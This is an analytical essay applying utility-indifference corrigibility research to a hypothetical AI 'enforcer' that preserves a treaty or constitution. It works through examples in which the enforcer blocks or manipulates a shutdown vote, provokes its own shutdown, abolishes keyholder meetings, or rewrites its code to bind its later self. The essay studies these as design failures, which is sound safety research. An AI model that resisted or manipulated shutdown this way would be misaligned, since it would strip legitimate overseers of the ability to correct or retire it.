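# Utility indifference in an AI enforcer built to preserve an order

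## An AI enforcer and the decision to switch it off

An AI enforcer is a highly capable AI system whose final goal is for some political or security order to persist. An order includes both rules and the arrangements that keep them in force. It might be a peace treaty between major powers, a ban on certain weapons or an entire constitution. Nobody has built an enforcer, but several writers on AI have proposed one, often as a way to get through the dangerous years in which machines overtake human abilities. They generally want some lawful procedure for changing or retiring it.

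An AI enforcer that pursues only an order's survival has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, including the people entitled to do so, if the order would collapse sooner without it. Utility indifference is one proposed remedy. The term covers a family of constructions that adjust an agent's goal so that it neither gains nor loses anything from a decision to shut it down. Researchers developed the idea for AI agents in general, whatever their goals, and found defects in it early on. An enforcer looks like a hard test of the idea because preserving an order conflicts with allowing shutdown.

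### Proposals for an enforcer

Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes that a leading power or coalition build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the single, narrow job of keeping world peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft, preserves its monopoly on force, and does little else. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea. Neyman imagines a world in which the United States and China are racing towards ASI, the step from human decision-making to superintelligence takes a year or two, and developers have more or less worked out how to make an AI trustworthy. The watchman could then be central to a treaty that ends the race.

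The watchman's duties would include stopping invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival ASIs that might overpower it. National governments would still handle ordinary crime. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would first announce that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring people. It would also protect itself by blocking attempts to shut it down or change its aims "except through procedures agreed upon in advance".

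Neyman thinks there should probably be a process for amending the watchman's duties or retiring it altogether, and that it should be difficult, requiring a consensus of the world's major powers. Neyman is unsure how to specify the conditions, except that they should not name the United States or China, because neither may matter much in a hundred years. A commenter on the post argued that the terms of any negotiated exit depend on what happens if the negotiation fails. Today the last resort is war, which the watchman will have abolished. Another commenter worried that a global monopoly on violence comes close to global authoritarianism and could turn out corrupted, misaligned or permanent, which is a good reason to want an off switch that works.

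In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to set up institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for a very long time. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Such an institution would stop only if something outside forced it to or its own values implied that it should. A lawful shutdown procedure tries to use the second route. They think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. They also see a use for enforcers in diplomacy. Parties who disagree about values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the military means to uphold it. Each side could then make promises that would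 not otherwise be credible.

The philosopher William MacAskill turns this argument into a recipe in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that a dominant power, a dominant coalition or a world government wants to fix a constitution in place. It could:

1. train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal;
2. give that AGI the power to enforce it, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in disputes;
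3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single loss destroys it;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that working versions have kept their goals as they learn.

Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty.

The third and fourth steps guard against accident and drift, but they also make the enforcer harder to switch off. When copies are kept in many places and every armed system serves the same goal, nobody can end the arrangement by unplugging one machine. The keyholders, meaning the people or bodies entitled to decide on shutdown, can announce a decision, but carrying it out is largely up to the enforcer.

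In the newest version of the idea, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) would have every spacecraft that leaves the solar system carry an ASI to enforce a short universal code in the colony it founds. The watchmen would accept policy updates from legitimate authorities, for instance after a universal vote, and could switch themselves off once the settled galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. The essay acknowledges that a code that is too hard to update may close off moral and social progress, while rogue actors will rewrite one that is too easy to update. Its authors would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

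All of these writers assume or argue that builders will eventually be able to give an AI the goal they choose, but they say much less about which goal would lead an enforcer to accept being switched off. This problem is harder for an enforcer than for most AI systems because its job includes resisting shutdown. Neyman's watchman must defeat every unauthorised attempt to stop it, so it will have the skill and the means to defeat an authorised one.

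### A model of shutdown

The technical literature usually treats such a system as a maximiser of expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Real AI systems may not work this way. Finnveden and colleagues leave open whether an AGI would have an explicit utility function or, like a human, a collection of heuristics and intuitions. The assumption is still useful because it lets us calculate the system's incentives.

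In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used utility indifference to study an agent with a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They point out that an agent with almost any utility function has an incentive to prevent its shutdown, since it can achieve more of what it values by continuing to run. This incentive does little harm in a simple program, but it becomes a problem once the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, guarding the button, manipulating the people who might press it, or building new agents that have no button.

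Their model has three steps.

1. The agent takes a first action, *a*₁.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, *o*, which tells it whether they pressed.
3. The agent takes a final action, *a*₂.

The probability of each observation may depend on the first action, written *p*(*o*; *a*₁), and this is how influence over the button enters the model. The agent plans backwards. For every combination of first action and observation it works out the best final action, *A*₂(*a*₁, *o*). It then picks the first action with the highest value of

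Σ *p*(*o*; *a*₁) · *U*(*a*₁, *o*, *A*₂(*a*₁, *o*)),

where the sum runs over all possible observations.

For an enforcer, the keyholders take the place of the programmers, and the button may be a vote. The button is pressed when the keyholders decide on shutdown and signal that decision to the enforcer. In the first step, the enforcer governs as usual or interferes with the coming vote. In the second it learns the result, and in the third it carries on or halts.

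The overall utility function *U* combines two parts. Normal utility, U_N, is what the designers want the agent to maximise until the shutdown button is pressed. Shutdown utility, U_S, applies after that and rewards halting fully and safely. Soares and colleagues take U_S as given but admit that this is unrealistic, because safe shutdown is hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger bystanders if it immediately gave up control of its heavy machinery, but dismantling the site first could keep parts of the agent running for days. An enforcer halfway through disarming an army would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

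The designers' task is to combine U_N and U_S so that the result meets five requirements:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if a press occurs.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to cause a press, whether by pressing the button itself or by provoking someone else to.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
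5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

A subagent is any further system that the agent creates to do part of its work. The fourth requirement matters because an enforcer would consist mostly of subagents: monitoring programs, military robots, and the improved versions of itself that Neyman expects it to build to stay ahead of other AIs. The keyholders would achieve little by shutting down the original if the robots kept operating.

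"Corrigibility" (2015) reports that no known utility function met all five requirements. It rejects the obvious shortcut of keeping the original goal and adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. The agent would still gain from avoiding shutdown, so it would have a reason to search for methods that the penalties don't cover. The paper regards any system that runs such a search as badly designed, even if the search is likely to fail. The same objection applies to an enforcer whose founders simply write "do not obstruct the vote" into its rules, because a superhuman system can affect a vote in many ways that no drafter would think to call obstruction.

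### A worked example

Published analyses of utility indifference cover agents with arbitrary goals, and none of those found for this report is about an enforcer. The application to an enforcer here and below is original and derived from the published formulas. The figures are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Let U_N be the number of years the order lasts. With the enforcer running, a stable order lasts 100 years and an order that falls into crisis lasts 20. The probability of a crisis is 0.25, so with the enforcer running the order is expected to last 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 years. The keyholders will vote for shutdown with probability 0.1, whether or not there is a crisis. If they do, the enforcer halts and the order lasts another 10 years.

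Suppose first that the founders have done nothing special about shutdown. The enforcer maximises U_N throughout, and U_S plays no part. If it leaves the vote alone, it faces four possibilities:

| What happens | Probability | Years the order lasts | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No press, stable order | 0.675 | 100 | 67.5 |
| No press, crisis | 0.225 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Press, otherwise stable order | 0.075 | 10 | 0.75 |
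| Press, order in crisis | 0.025 | 10 | 0.25 |

The total is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73 years. Now suppose the enforcer can also make sure that the vote fails, but doing so shortens the order's life by one year, perhaps because the interference uses up resources or some public trust. That option yields 80 − 1 = 79 years. Since 79 is more than 73, the enforcer blocks the vote.

The enforcer's continued operation matters only because the order lasts longer with the enforcer than without it. U_N has no term for that operation itself, and this result does not depend on the enforcer wishing to survive or being hostile to the keyholders.

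The result also doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The enforcer's expected gain from blocking is the probability of a press times the years it would lose to one, here 0.1 × (80 − 10) = 7 years, so it will block if doing so means giving up fewer than seven years. Making shutdown rare, as Neyman's consensus rule would, weakens this incentive. With a probability of 0.01, the gain falls to 0.7 years, and the enforcer would no longer give up a full year to block. But a consensus rule also makes blocking easier. The enforcer doesn't have to stop a vote or seize a building if it can persuade a single major power to hold out, and that might take a superhuman negotiator very little effort.

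The enforcer's incentive to block the vote is strongest when the order is working as designed. If the enforcer already knows that a crisis is under way, leaving the vote alone gives 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 years and blocking it gives 20 − 1 = 19, so it gains nothing by blocking. If it knows that the order is stable, leaving the vote alone gives 91 years and blocking it gives 99. An off switch matters most for keyholders who have come to think that a stable order is unjust or that the founders specified it badly, but in this example they would meet strong opposition, while keyholders who want to end an order because it is failing would meet little.

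The founders could change the enforcer's incentives by changing the world it faces. If they prepared human institutions to preserve the order for 80 years after a shutdown, the enforcer would have no reason to use resources to block the vote. If the order would last 100 years without it, the enforcer would have an incentive to make sure the vote went against it, because it would then forecast up to 100 years, depending on the resources it used, rather than the 82 it would forecast by waiting. The founders are unlikely to balance the outcomes exactly, and the balance would not last long as forecasts changed. Utility indifference aims for the same balance within the utility function, by adding a compensation term to the utility the enforcer receives after a press.

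## How the compensation is calculated

The simplest compensation is a fixed amount of utility for shutting down, and Soares and colleagues begin with this case. After a press, the agent receives a constant, c, if its final action counts as a shutdown, and a lower constant otherwise. An enforcer with this utility function would halt after any press, however small c was, because any other action would earn it less. The size of c matters before a press, when the enforcer can still influence the vote and compares c with the years of order it expects from carrying on.

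### A fixed payoff

In the running example, with a forecast of 80 years and a 0.1 chance of a press, leaving the vote alone is now worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × c = 72 + 0.1c. Blocking it loses one year, so it is still worth 79. The enforcer therefore blocks the vote if c is below 70.

The enforcer could also make sure the keyholders press the button by provoking them, which is worth exactly c. That is better for the enforcer than leaving the vote alone if c is above 80. It could do a great deal of damage without lowering its payoff, since after a press it no longer counts the years the order lasts. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent with too high a payoff for a press, and no access to its own button, might do harm on purpose to make people press it.

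Their Theorems 1 and 2 put this in general form. Take any action that costs the agent some normal utility but makes a press less likely. By Theorem 1, there is a threshold for c below which the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone. Theorem 2 is the mirror image: if an action costs some normal utility but makes a press more likely, there is a threshold for c above which the agent prefers it. The proof of Theorem 1 supplies a value for the threshold:

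v_N(blocking) − χ · *p* / δ

Here χ is the cost of blocking, *p* is the probability that the button is not pressed if the agent leaves it alone, and δ is how much blocking raises that probability. In the example, the formula gives 79 − 1 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 70, as before.

Choosing c = 75 would leave the founders room for error only while blocking greatly reduced the enforcer's utility. If the enforcer could talk one major power out of the necessary consensus and lose only a tenth of a year of utility, the threshold would rise to 79.9 − 0.9 = 79, and 75 would be too low. As the loss from manipulation shrinks, the only safe value approaches 80, the utility available without a press.

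The problem can arise even if the agent has no utility function. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates a more general theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans backwards, and that it has no intrinsic preference about whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers its prospects without one, and cause a press if it prefers its prospects with one.

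Thorstad doubts that this tells us much about an agent that people have asked to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing may end in catastrophe, and an agent that cares about human preferences may mind having defied the request. These replies seem weaker against an enforcer whose only goal is that the order persists. It would treat a vote for shutdown as a reason to halt only if the vote were evidence that the order would last longer without the enforcer. But the keyholders may be voting for shutdown because they want the order to end.

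Even if blocking still means giving up a year, a payoff of 75 stops working once the enforcer learns more about how long the order will last. Suppose it discovers before the vote that the order is in crisis and will last 20 years. Leaving the vote alone is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 75 = 25.5, and guaranteeing a press is worth 75, so the enforcer seeks its own shutdown. If it discovers instead that the order is stable and will last 100 years, leaving the vote alone is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 75 = 97.5. Blocking is worth 99, so the enforcer gives up the year to block.

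No other constant would do better, because c must be at least 90 to stop the enforcer from blocking a press in a stable order and at most 20 to stop it from provoking one in a crisis. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an explanatory post on the work of Soares and colleagues, illustrates the same failure with a casino game. A blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, and a red box holds $50. The gambler gets the red box if anyone presses a button and the blue box otherwise. The gambler has no reason to interfere while the coin is hidden, but once it is visible, the gambler wants the button pressed on tails and left alone on heads.

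### Pairing worlds that share a history

The compensation therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to do this in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard before it defected. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, taking control would only complicate its plan. It would most likely defect without doing so, and the guard could destroy it.

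Setting those two values equal by hand would require the designers to know how much utility the AI gets from defecting. If they knew that, they could simply make defection worthless. Armstrong's construction works on a utility function *u* that nobody fully understands:

1. Choose an event X with two possible outcomes, 1 and 0.
2. Sort the possible worlds in which X takes place into groups, so that all the worlds in a group E have the same history up to X.
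3. Split each group into E1, the worlds where X = 1, and E0, the worlds where X = 0. Write U(E1) and U(E0) for the expected utility of each half.
4. Give the agent a new utility function, *v*. It equals *u* everywhere except in the E1 worlds, where *v* = *u* − U(E1) + U(E0).

For the enforcer, let X = 1 mean that it shuts down, and suppose it will know before X whether the order is stable or in crisis, which gives two groups of worlds. In the stable group, the order lasts 10 years after a shutdown and 100 years otherwise, so the correction is −10 + 100 = +90. In the crisis group, it lasts 10 years after a shutdown and 20 years otherwise, so the correction is −10 + 20 = +10. After the correction, shutting down is worth as much as carrying on, which is 100 in the stable group and 20 in the crisis group.

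Within any group, the average of *v* over the E1 worlds is U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0), which is also the average of *v* over the E0 worlds. The worlds in a group look identical until X happens, so anything the agent learns before then can rule out the whole group but not only its E1 worlds or only its E0 worlds, and the two averages stay equal. The agent therefore gains nothing from a higher or lower probability that X = 1.

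Humans could not sort all possible worlds in this way. Armstrong thinks the AI would be much better at it, but notes that leaving the task to it could be dangerous. The AI can at least start with coarse groups and refine them later. If the enforcer could not yet tell a stable order from a crisis, it would use one correction for both, −10 + 80 = +70. When it learned to tell them apart, the separate corrections would average 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70, so its earlier calculations would still be right. This works because X is independent of everything that came before it. Votes are rarely independent of earlier events, and Armstrong recommends something like a quantum measurement for X.

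*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) explains why the intervention targets the agent's values rather than making it believe, as people had sometimes suggested, that nobody would ever press its off button. That belief is hard to define in basic terms, and putting false beliefs into a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. An indifferent agent can know exactly how likely its shutdown is.

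### The compensation term

In the detonator story the explosives do all the work, and the AI does not have to cooperate. An enforcer would have to carry out most of its own shutdown, so it needs a goal to pursue after a press. Soares and colleagues therefore combine Armstrong's idea with a separate shutdown utility:

- If there is no press, U = U_N.
- If there is a press, U = U_S + f(*a*₁).

The compensation term, f, depends on the agent's first action:

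f(*a*₁) = v_N(*a*₁) − v_S(*a*₁)

The compensation consists of a bonus and a penalty. The bonus, v_N, replaces the normal utility the agent would have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The penalty, v_S, subtracts the shutdown utility the agent expects to earn after a press, which removes its reason to cause one.

We can calculate f even though its definition looks circular. To calculate v_S, we need to know what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, and U contains f. By the time the agent chooses its final action, its first action is in the past and f is a constant. Adding a constant to every option does not change which option is best. We can therefore work out the final action from U_S alone and calculate f afterwards. This also proves Theorem 3, that once the agent observes a press, it chooses its final action exactly as an agent with utility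 U_S would.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. If there is no press, the expected value of U is v_N(*a*₁) by definition. If there is a press, it is

v_S(*a*₁) + f(*a*₁) = v_S(*a*₁) + v_N(*a*₁) − v_S(*a*₁) = v_N(*a*₁).

The expected value is v_N(*a*₁) in both cases, so their weighted average is also v_N(*a*₁), whatever the probability of a press. The agent therefore always prefers whichever first action has the higher v_N and will not give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

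Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. The agent chooses its first action exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes the press will not happen. If the press does not happen, the agent also chooses its final action like an ordinary U_N-maximiser.

Now let U_S be 1 for a full halt and 0 for anything less. If the enforcer leaves the vote alone, v_N is 80, v_S is 1 and f is 79. The outcome is then worth 80 without a press and 1 + 79 = 80 with one. Blocking is worth 79, so the enforcer leaves the vote alone. Suppose provoking a near-certain press would also shorten the order by a year. For that action v_N is 79 and f is 78, so provoking is worth 79 as well. If news arrives before the vote, the enforcer recalculates f from its new forecast. The table compares the results with the fixed payoff of 75.

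| What the enforcer knows | Payment after a press | Leave the vote alone | Block it | Provoke a near-certain press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Fixed at 75 | 79.5 | 79 | about 75 |
| The order is in crisis | Fixed at 75 | 25.5 | 19 | about 75 |
| The order is stable | Fixed at 75 | 97.5 | 99 | about 75 |
| Nothing new | U_S + f | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| The order is in crisis | U_S + f | 20 | 19 | 19 |
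| The order is stable | U_S + f | 100 | 99 | 99 |

With the compensation term, leaving the vote alone is the best option in every row. In the last column, the press is nearly certain rather than certain because v_N is an average over cases without a press. If a press were certain, there would be no such cases and f would be undefined.

Armstrong's post *Proper value learning through indifference* introduces the same kind of compensation as a bargain. In its example, a donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Anyone who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam need only give the foundation £9 a day in return, because the donor values £10 to Oxfam as much as £1 to the foundation. Fair compensation is the difference in value between the two options.

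The donor measures both options by the same values, however, and the post shows that this goes wrong for an agent whose goal is about to change. A shutdown would reduce the years of order from 80 to 10, a loss of 70. If the founders added 70 to U_S, a press would be worth 71. If they had scored a full halt as 1,000 instead of 1, it would be worth 1,070. Whether the enforcer preferred to avoid shutdown or to seek it would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Subtracting v_S, which uses the new goal's own scale, removes this dependence. With a score of 1,000, f is −920, and a press is worth 80 again.

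*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the compensation with a robot at a concert venue. The robot first gives wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If it adds up its rewards from both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband, because it expects a reward of 0.99 per customer from doing so and only about 0.50 from judging by how old people look. The remedy is a one-off compensation when the robot changes jobs, equal to the reward it would have expected from continuing the old job minus the reward it now expects from the new one. Extra wristbands then lower the compensation by as much as they raise the expected reward from serving drinks, so the robot goes back to judging people's age.

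Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that an agent has no incentive to keep such a correction, because deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest making the correction more stable by subtracting slightly less than the full penalty. If the founders subtracted 99% of v_S, a press would be worth 80.01 years to the enforcer. This would give it a small incentive to get itself shut down, equal to about four days of order.

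The theorems also don't guarantee that shutdown will still be possible, or useful, when someone presses the button. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) lists assumptions under which utility indifference makes an agent follow shutdown instructions and benefits the user. The behaviour that best serves the agent's normal goal must leave the human vigilant and the agent and any subagents able to shut down. The agent must also give some probability to every instruction the human might send, and caution must not hinder its normal goal. These assumptions are demanding for an enforcer. The last, for example, would hold only if keeping its forces ready for a safe halt never shortened the time the order lasts.

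### Choosing the baseline

The bonus replaces what the agent would have expected without a shutdown, and that baseline can be defined in more than one way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much can depend on the definition. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model in which a machine learns what a human wants partly from the human's behaviour. In Carey's games, an AI system has a one-in-ten chance of having a sign error in its reward function. Without an off switch, the human loses 50 units to the error in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, and can never gain more than 2. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can expect to gain 0.9. But the human can give that instruction only in a certain state, and the system may find a way to avoid it.

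Carey first sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the system would expect from carrying on from the shutdown state. If avoiding that state would yield slightly less reward than passing through it, the system passes through, and the human can still shut it down. If avoiding it would yield slightly more, perhaps because the system can put the button's parts to another use, the system avoids it, and the human then has no strategy with a positive expected result.

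Suppose the keyholders are about to hold a meeting that is sure to vote for shutdown. Once the meeting opens, the enforcer would expect the order to last 80 more years if it carried on, so its compensation for shutting down is 80. Before the meeting opens, the enforcer could abolish it and move its guards to a troubled border, which would make the order last half a year longer. Abolishing the meeting is then worth 80.5 to the enforcer and allowing it is worth 80, so the enforcer abolishes it.

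Soares and colleagues' compensation term leaves the same gap. It stops the enforcer from giving up utility to change the chance of a press, but the enforcer still has reason to take an action that adds to v_N, even if it also makes a press less likely or impossible. Such actions may be common for an enforcer. Watching dissidents and restricting political gatherings could make an order last longer, and would also make a lawful vote to end it harder to organise.

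Carey suggests an alternative baseline, the utility the system would expect if it avoided shutdown. A shutdown would then be worth 80.5, and the enforcer would neither gain nor lose by abolishing the meeting, so its choice would often be undefined. Carey considers letting the human break ties, but the agent would then defer to the human whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a related method, which rewards an agent as if it had refused a change of goal without penalty and breaks the tie with a small bonus for accepting.

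The alternative baseline also causes a problem for an enforcer when the outcome of the vote is uncertain. If the meeting will vote for shutdown with probability 0.1, letting it go ahead is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 80.5 = 80.05, so the enforcer still prefers to abolish the meeting for 80.5. To make the meeting acceptable, the founders would have to raise the compensation for a shutdown to 85. But once the meeting opened, a press would be worth 85 and no press 80, so the enforcer would have a reason to sway the vote towards shutdown.

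*Indifference utility functions*, a note by Armstrong, uses another baseline. The agent receives what it would have expected if people had pressed the button but the change of goal had failed. This makes it indifferent to the change of goal, but not to the press. The difference would hardly matter to an agent that makes paperclips, but a vote to end an order is a major event for that order. Suppose such a vote would shake confidence so badly that the order would last only 60 years even if the enforcer kept running. A press is then worth 60, leaving the vote alone is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78, and blocking it is worth 79. The enforcer therefore blocks the vote to prevent the loss of confidence, even though it is fully compensated for its own shutdown.

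### Repeated decisions

The three-step model has a single vote, but a real enforcer would make decisions every day for decades while its forecasts changed. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, sets out a dilemma for such agents and credits the underlying argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. The entry calls the compensation an offset, which equals the highest normal utility the agent can expect minus the highest shutdown utility it can expect. The agent recalculates the offset over time.

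Suppose the enforcer's forecast today is 80 years, so its offset is 79 and a press is worth 80. Tomorrow it will learn whether the order is stable or in crisis, and its offset will change to 99 if the order is stable or 19 if it is in crisis. The vote comes after that. How should today's enforcer value a press that happens after tomorrow's news?

The AI might use today's offset, so that a press is worth 80 whatever the news. It then disagrees with its later self, which will use the new offset and leave the vote alone. Under today's offset, leaving the vote alone is a mistake. In a crisis, leaving it alone is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26, and provoking a press is worth 80. In a stable order, leaving it alone is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98, and blocking it is worth 99.

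If today's enforcer could force its later self to provoke a press in a crisis and block the vote otherwise, it would expect 0.75 × 99 + 0.25 × 80 = 94.25 years of order. If it lets its later self decide, it expects only 80. The enforcer would therefore give up as much as 14 years of order to bind its later self, for instance by rewriting its own code to freeze the offset. Doing so would bring back the faults of the fixed payoff.

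Alternatively, the enforcer could account for future offsets in its plans and value a press at what it will be worth when it comes. A press is then worth 20 in a crisis and 100 in a stable order, and the enforcer's present and later valuations agree. But it also stops caring how well a shutdown would go. If a plan would leave half its robots running after a press, U_S might score this as 0.5 instead of 1. The offset would then rise from 79 to 79.5, and the enforcer would still expect 80. Arbital concludes that such an agent behaves as if normal utility were its entire utility function. The entry suggests being suspicious of any design that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function, as the penalty does.

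Soares and colleagues include the future offsets in the calculation, and note that in settings with many actions and observations, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. Armstrong's 2015 paper uses a similar method for an agent whose goal changes repeatedly. Each change adds a new pair of constants, chosen to keep the agent's total expected utility the same. The method works only if the utility the agent can produce is bounded. A later post by Armstrong, *Indifference* (2019), extends the approach to several agents, each indifferent to changes in the others' goals as well as its own. An enforcer with copies in many places would need a similar extension, because a copy that accepted its own shutdown might still resist the others' shutdown.

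Armstrong accepts that an agent with these constants would sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain in what it values now. The 2015 paper says that this behavior is required for indifference but may still be undesirable.

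## Turning the persistence of an order into a utility function

The forecast of 80 years has so far been assumed. In practice it would depend on how the founders write U_N, and they could turn "the order should persist" into a number in several ways. The choice affects how much a press has to be worth to the enforcer, and with some goals the compensation term has no value.

### Four ways to write the goal

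Suppose that while the enforcer runs, the order has the same probability of collapsing, *h*, in every year. The probability that it survives *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Its expected duration, counting the year in which it collapses, is

1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … = 1/*h*.

That is 100 years if the yearly risk is 1%, and 1,000 years if it is 0.1%. An enforcer that gets better at its job therefore needs more compensation, because a press then has to be worth 1,000 years instead of 100.

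The philosophy paper *High risk, low reward* values humanity's future with nearly the same sum, but it counts in centuries and leaves out the one in which the catastrophe happens. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as a single century, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand times as much. If the risk is otherwise the same in every century, lowering it in the present century alone adds at most one century's worth of value, whether the risk is high or low.

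Something similar holds for an enforcer that can only postpone its shutdown. Suppose the order faces a 10% yearly risk of ending after the enforcer is shut down, so that it then lasts 10 years on average. If the enforcer delays shutdown by a year, the order lasts an average of 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 years when the yearly risk under the enforcer is 1%, and 10.99 years when it is 0.1%. The delay adds less than a year in either case. Blocking shutdown for good adds 90 years in the first case and 990 in the second. So a long forecast for the order under the enforcer mainly increases the gain from lasting interference with shutdown.

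The founders could instead discount the future, for instance by valuing each year 1% less than the year before. They could also have the enforcer maximise the probability that the order is still in force on a fixed date, or the probability that it never collapses.

| Goal | Yearly risk 1% | Yearly risk 0.1% | Yearly risk 10%, after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years the order lasts | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
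| Years, discounted at 1% | 50 | 91 | 9 |
| Probability of surviving 100 years | 37% | 90% | 0.003% |
| Probability of surviving forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discounted total can never exceed 100, even with no risk. But discounting also makes the year 500 years from now count for less than 1% as much as this one, so the enforcer gives little weight to the distant future.

A fixed date also limits the stakes, but it would give the enforcer no reason to make the order last beyond that date. If the order were certain to collapse before then, the enforcer would also have no reason to slow the collapse. Counting the years the order survives up to the date would give it a reason to slow the collapse, but still no reason to preserve the order afterward.

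Survival forever is the strangest of the four goals, because any constant risk of collapse, however small, reduces its probability to zero and leaves all the enforcer's options tied. The goal can help the enforcer choose only if the risk keeps falling. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the order has about a 98% chance of never collapsing. But a regular vote with a constant chance of ending the order would reduce that chance to zero. Without compensation, an enforcer with this goal would have to abolish the vote or make sure that it always failed.

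### Forecasts with no finite value

An undiscounted count of years has a different problem, because any chance of the order lasting forever makes its expected duration infinite. *High risk, low reward* gets the same result for an act that removes all future risk to humanity, though it identifies no proposal that could do so.

The expected duration can be infinite even if the order is certain to collapse one day. Suppose the enforcer doesn't know the yearly risk of collapse and considers every value between 0 and 1% equally likely. Values between 0.1% and 1% contribute about 230 years to the expected duration. Values between 0.01% and 0.1% contribute another 230, because they are a tenth as likely but the order lasts ten times as long. Each further tenfold step towards zero adds the same amount, so the total has no limit.

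Wilkinson (2022) argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that this kind of trouble affects real decisions about humanity's long-term future. In one model, humanity spreads into isolated settlements, each at least as likely to found another as to die out. Life in them may be good or bad on average. Every possible outcome has a finite value, but the gains and losses, weighted by probability, each add up to infinity, so the expected value is undefined. If this model has any chance of being right, every option has an undefined expected value. An enforcer that travelled with such settlements and counted the years of order in each would forecast an infinite total. If it also subtracted years of tyranny, the forecast could be undefined.

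The compensation term, v_N − v_S, has to be a finite number, which is impossible if v_N is infinite. Allowing infinite values would not help, because governing well and governing badly would both have infinite value as long as each left some chance of the infinite prospect. The enforcer would then be indifferent to almost everything it did, not only to shutdown.

The published constructions rule this out by assumption. Soares and colleagues allow only finitely many actions and observations, and Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a world that ends after a set number of turns. Founders who wanted an order to last indefinitely would have to put a limit into the goal, by discounting or by capping the number of years that count. Wilkinson discusses another remedy, a risk-averse utility function, in which extra value counts for less the more there is already. Using the logarithm of the years would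 make the forecast finite in the unknown-risk example. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so a more extreme gamble could still make the forecast infinite.

Some ways of trimming extreme outcomes are incompatible with compensation. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) summarises a proposal by Armstrong for "anti-Pascaline" agents. If the cut-off is 1%, the agent treats the best 1% of outcomes as only as good as the outcome at the edge of that group, and does the same with the worst 1%. With the unknown risk, the agent counts the order as lasting at most 10,000 years, which gives a forecast of about 518 years.

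Suppose the founders set the value of a press at 518 as well. If the enforcer doesn't interfere with a vote that has a 0.1 chance of a press, the long-lasting outcomes make up a smaller share of all outcomes, the cut-off drops to 9,000 years, and the forecast drops to about 509. The enforcer would give up to nine years to block the vote, even though its compensation looked exact. A fixed cap doesn't have this defect because it doesn't change with the probability of a press.

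### Large forecasts and small errors

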